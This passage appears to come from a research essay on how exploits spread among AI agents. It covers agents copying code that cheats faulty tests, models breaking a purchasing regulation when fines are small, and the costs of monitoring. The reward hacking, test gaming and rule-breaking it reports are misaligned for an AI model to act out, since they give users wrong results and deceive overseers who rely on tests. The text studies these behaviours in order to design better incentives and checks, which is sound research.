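Stronger monitoring helped with the most damaging behaviour but cut output by 37.5% in teams with no bad player, because agents kept interrupting one another over ordinary delays. On these figures, if misplaced ingredients were the only threat, stronger monitoring would be worthwhile only when more than 59% of teams had a player misplacing them. The trade-off may depend on the kitchen layout, since across all three layouts, teams under ordinary monitoring averaged 7.4 soups with no bad player and 4.7 with misplaced ingredients.

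For code, a warning that names the faulty test may work better than one that names only the test's author. Vaid's successful warnings identified both the test and the rule it led agents to break.

### What an adoption bonus would add

As far as the published accounts show, none of these experiments rewarded an agent when others copied it. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the source agents earned their training reward by passing tests, before they had contact with the other agents. So exposure alone can be enough to spread an exploit. Whether rewarding adoption would make the problem worse depends on how it changes what contributors publish and what adopters see.

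When 96% of agents copy after one example, a bonus can't increase copying much. It could matter more where copying is less common, as in Vaid's unlabelled networks. Advertising alone might not help the contributor much, since 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater sent a message endorsing its own code, compared with 54 without the message. But a bonus could lead contributors to publish more exploits, and cheating rose with the number of accepted cheats in the record.

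The bonus would also discourage warnings, for the same reason that it discourages authors from withdrawing popular skills. In Vaid's task, an honest agent that reported the faulty test would have no accepted code for others to adopt, so it would earn no bonus unless the platform also rewarded useful reports.

The earlier example of the helper and the shortcut shows when the incentive favours bad work. The helper takes 2 points of effort and produces a gain of 1 point per adopter, while the shortcut takes 0.5 points of effort and produces a later loss of 1 point per adopter. The table shows what the contributor earns if it receives 1 point per adoption and three peers adopt the helper.

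| What happens to the shortcut | Contributor's pay for the helper | Contributor's pay for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All three peers see the flaw and refuse it | +1 | −0.5 |
| All three adopt it, and the contributor bears none of the loss | +1 | +2.5 |
| All three adopt it, and the contributor bears half the loss | +1 | +1 |
| All three adopt it, and the contributor bears the whole loss | +1 | −0.5 |

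The adoption bonus rewards the shortcut only when other agents can't see the flaw as they adopt it. The bonus stops favouring the shortcut over the helper once the contributor bears more than half of the later loss.

Exploits are harder to handle because the adopter may not lose anything. Vaid's agents could get their work accepted by copying the cheat, while a user of the code would have received wrong answers. If the platform deducted only the adopters' losses, it would deduct nothing from the contributor. More careful adopters might not help, since an agent rewarded for passing the test could understand the exploit and still adopt it. The platform would need to measure the user's loss, for example with hidden tests, and deduct it from the rewards of both the contributor and the adopters. Copying was useful under the earlier conditions because adopters could check a method and bear the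 results, but those conditions protect users only if the checks measure what users need.

Penalties might also influence agents that only hear about them. Vaid's line about the reversed acceptance mentioned a penalty, but the experiment could not separate the penalty's effect from the reversal's. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested 12 models as purchasing assistants that had to choose between cheap suppliers and certified ones costing nearly twice as much. When the prompt described a regulation backed by a small, unlikely fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8% of the time, compared with 92% after it read that a peer had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in two of the 12 models.

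A small penalty can backfire, however. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed the regulation when the prompt stated it as a command without mentioning a fine. It obeyed only 34% of the time when the fine was small and unlikely, but always when the fine was large and likely. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that a small fine makes breaking a rule seem like an option with a price. Contributors might treat a small deduction for bad code the same way, although the assistants in this study were choosing suppliers, not publishing work for others to copy.

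### An experiment that would separate exposure from payment

A direct test could use Vaid's shared record with live contributors instead of planted ones. Researchers would randomly assign teams to one of two groups, paying contributors per adoption in one and a fixed amount with the same expected total in the other. For half the teams in each group, they would also deduct from the contributor's pay any loss that hidden tests later revealed. The problems would need honest solutions that can pass the visible tests, so that paying per adoption could increase the spread of helpers as well as shortcuts.

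The researchers should record how many exploits contributors publish, how they describe them and whether they warn others about flaws. They should also show the published work to new agents that don't know about the adoption bonus, and measure what share of them copy each exploit. If contributors with the bonus publish more exploits than those without it, but the share of agents copying each one stays the same, the bonus spreads exploits by increasing the number published. If that share also rises, contributors have learned to make exploits more appealing. If neither changes, exploits are spreading because agents see them, and the bonus adds little.
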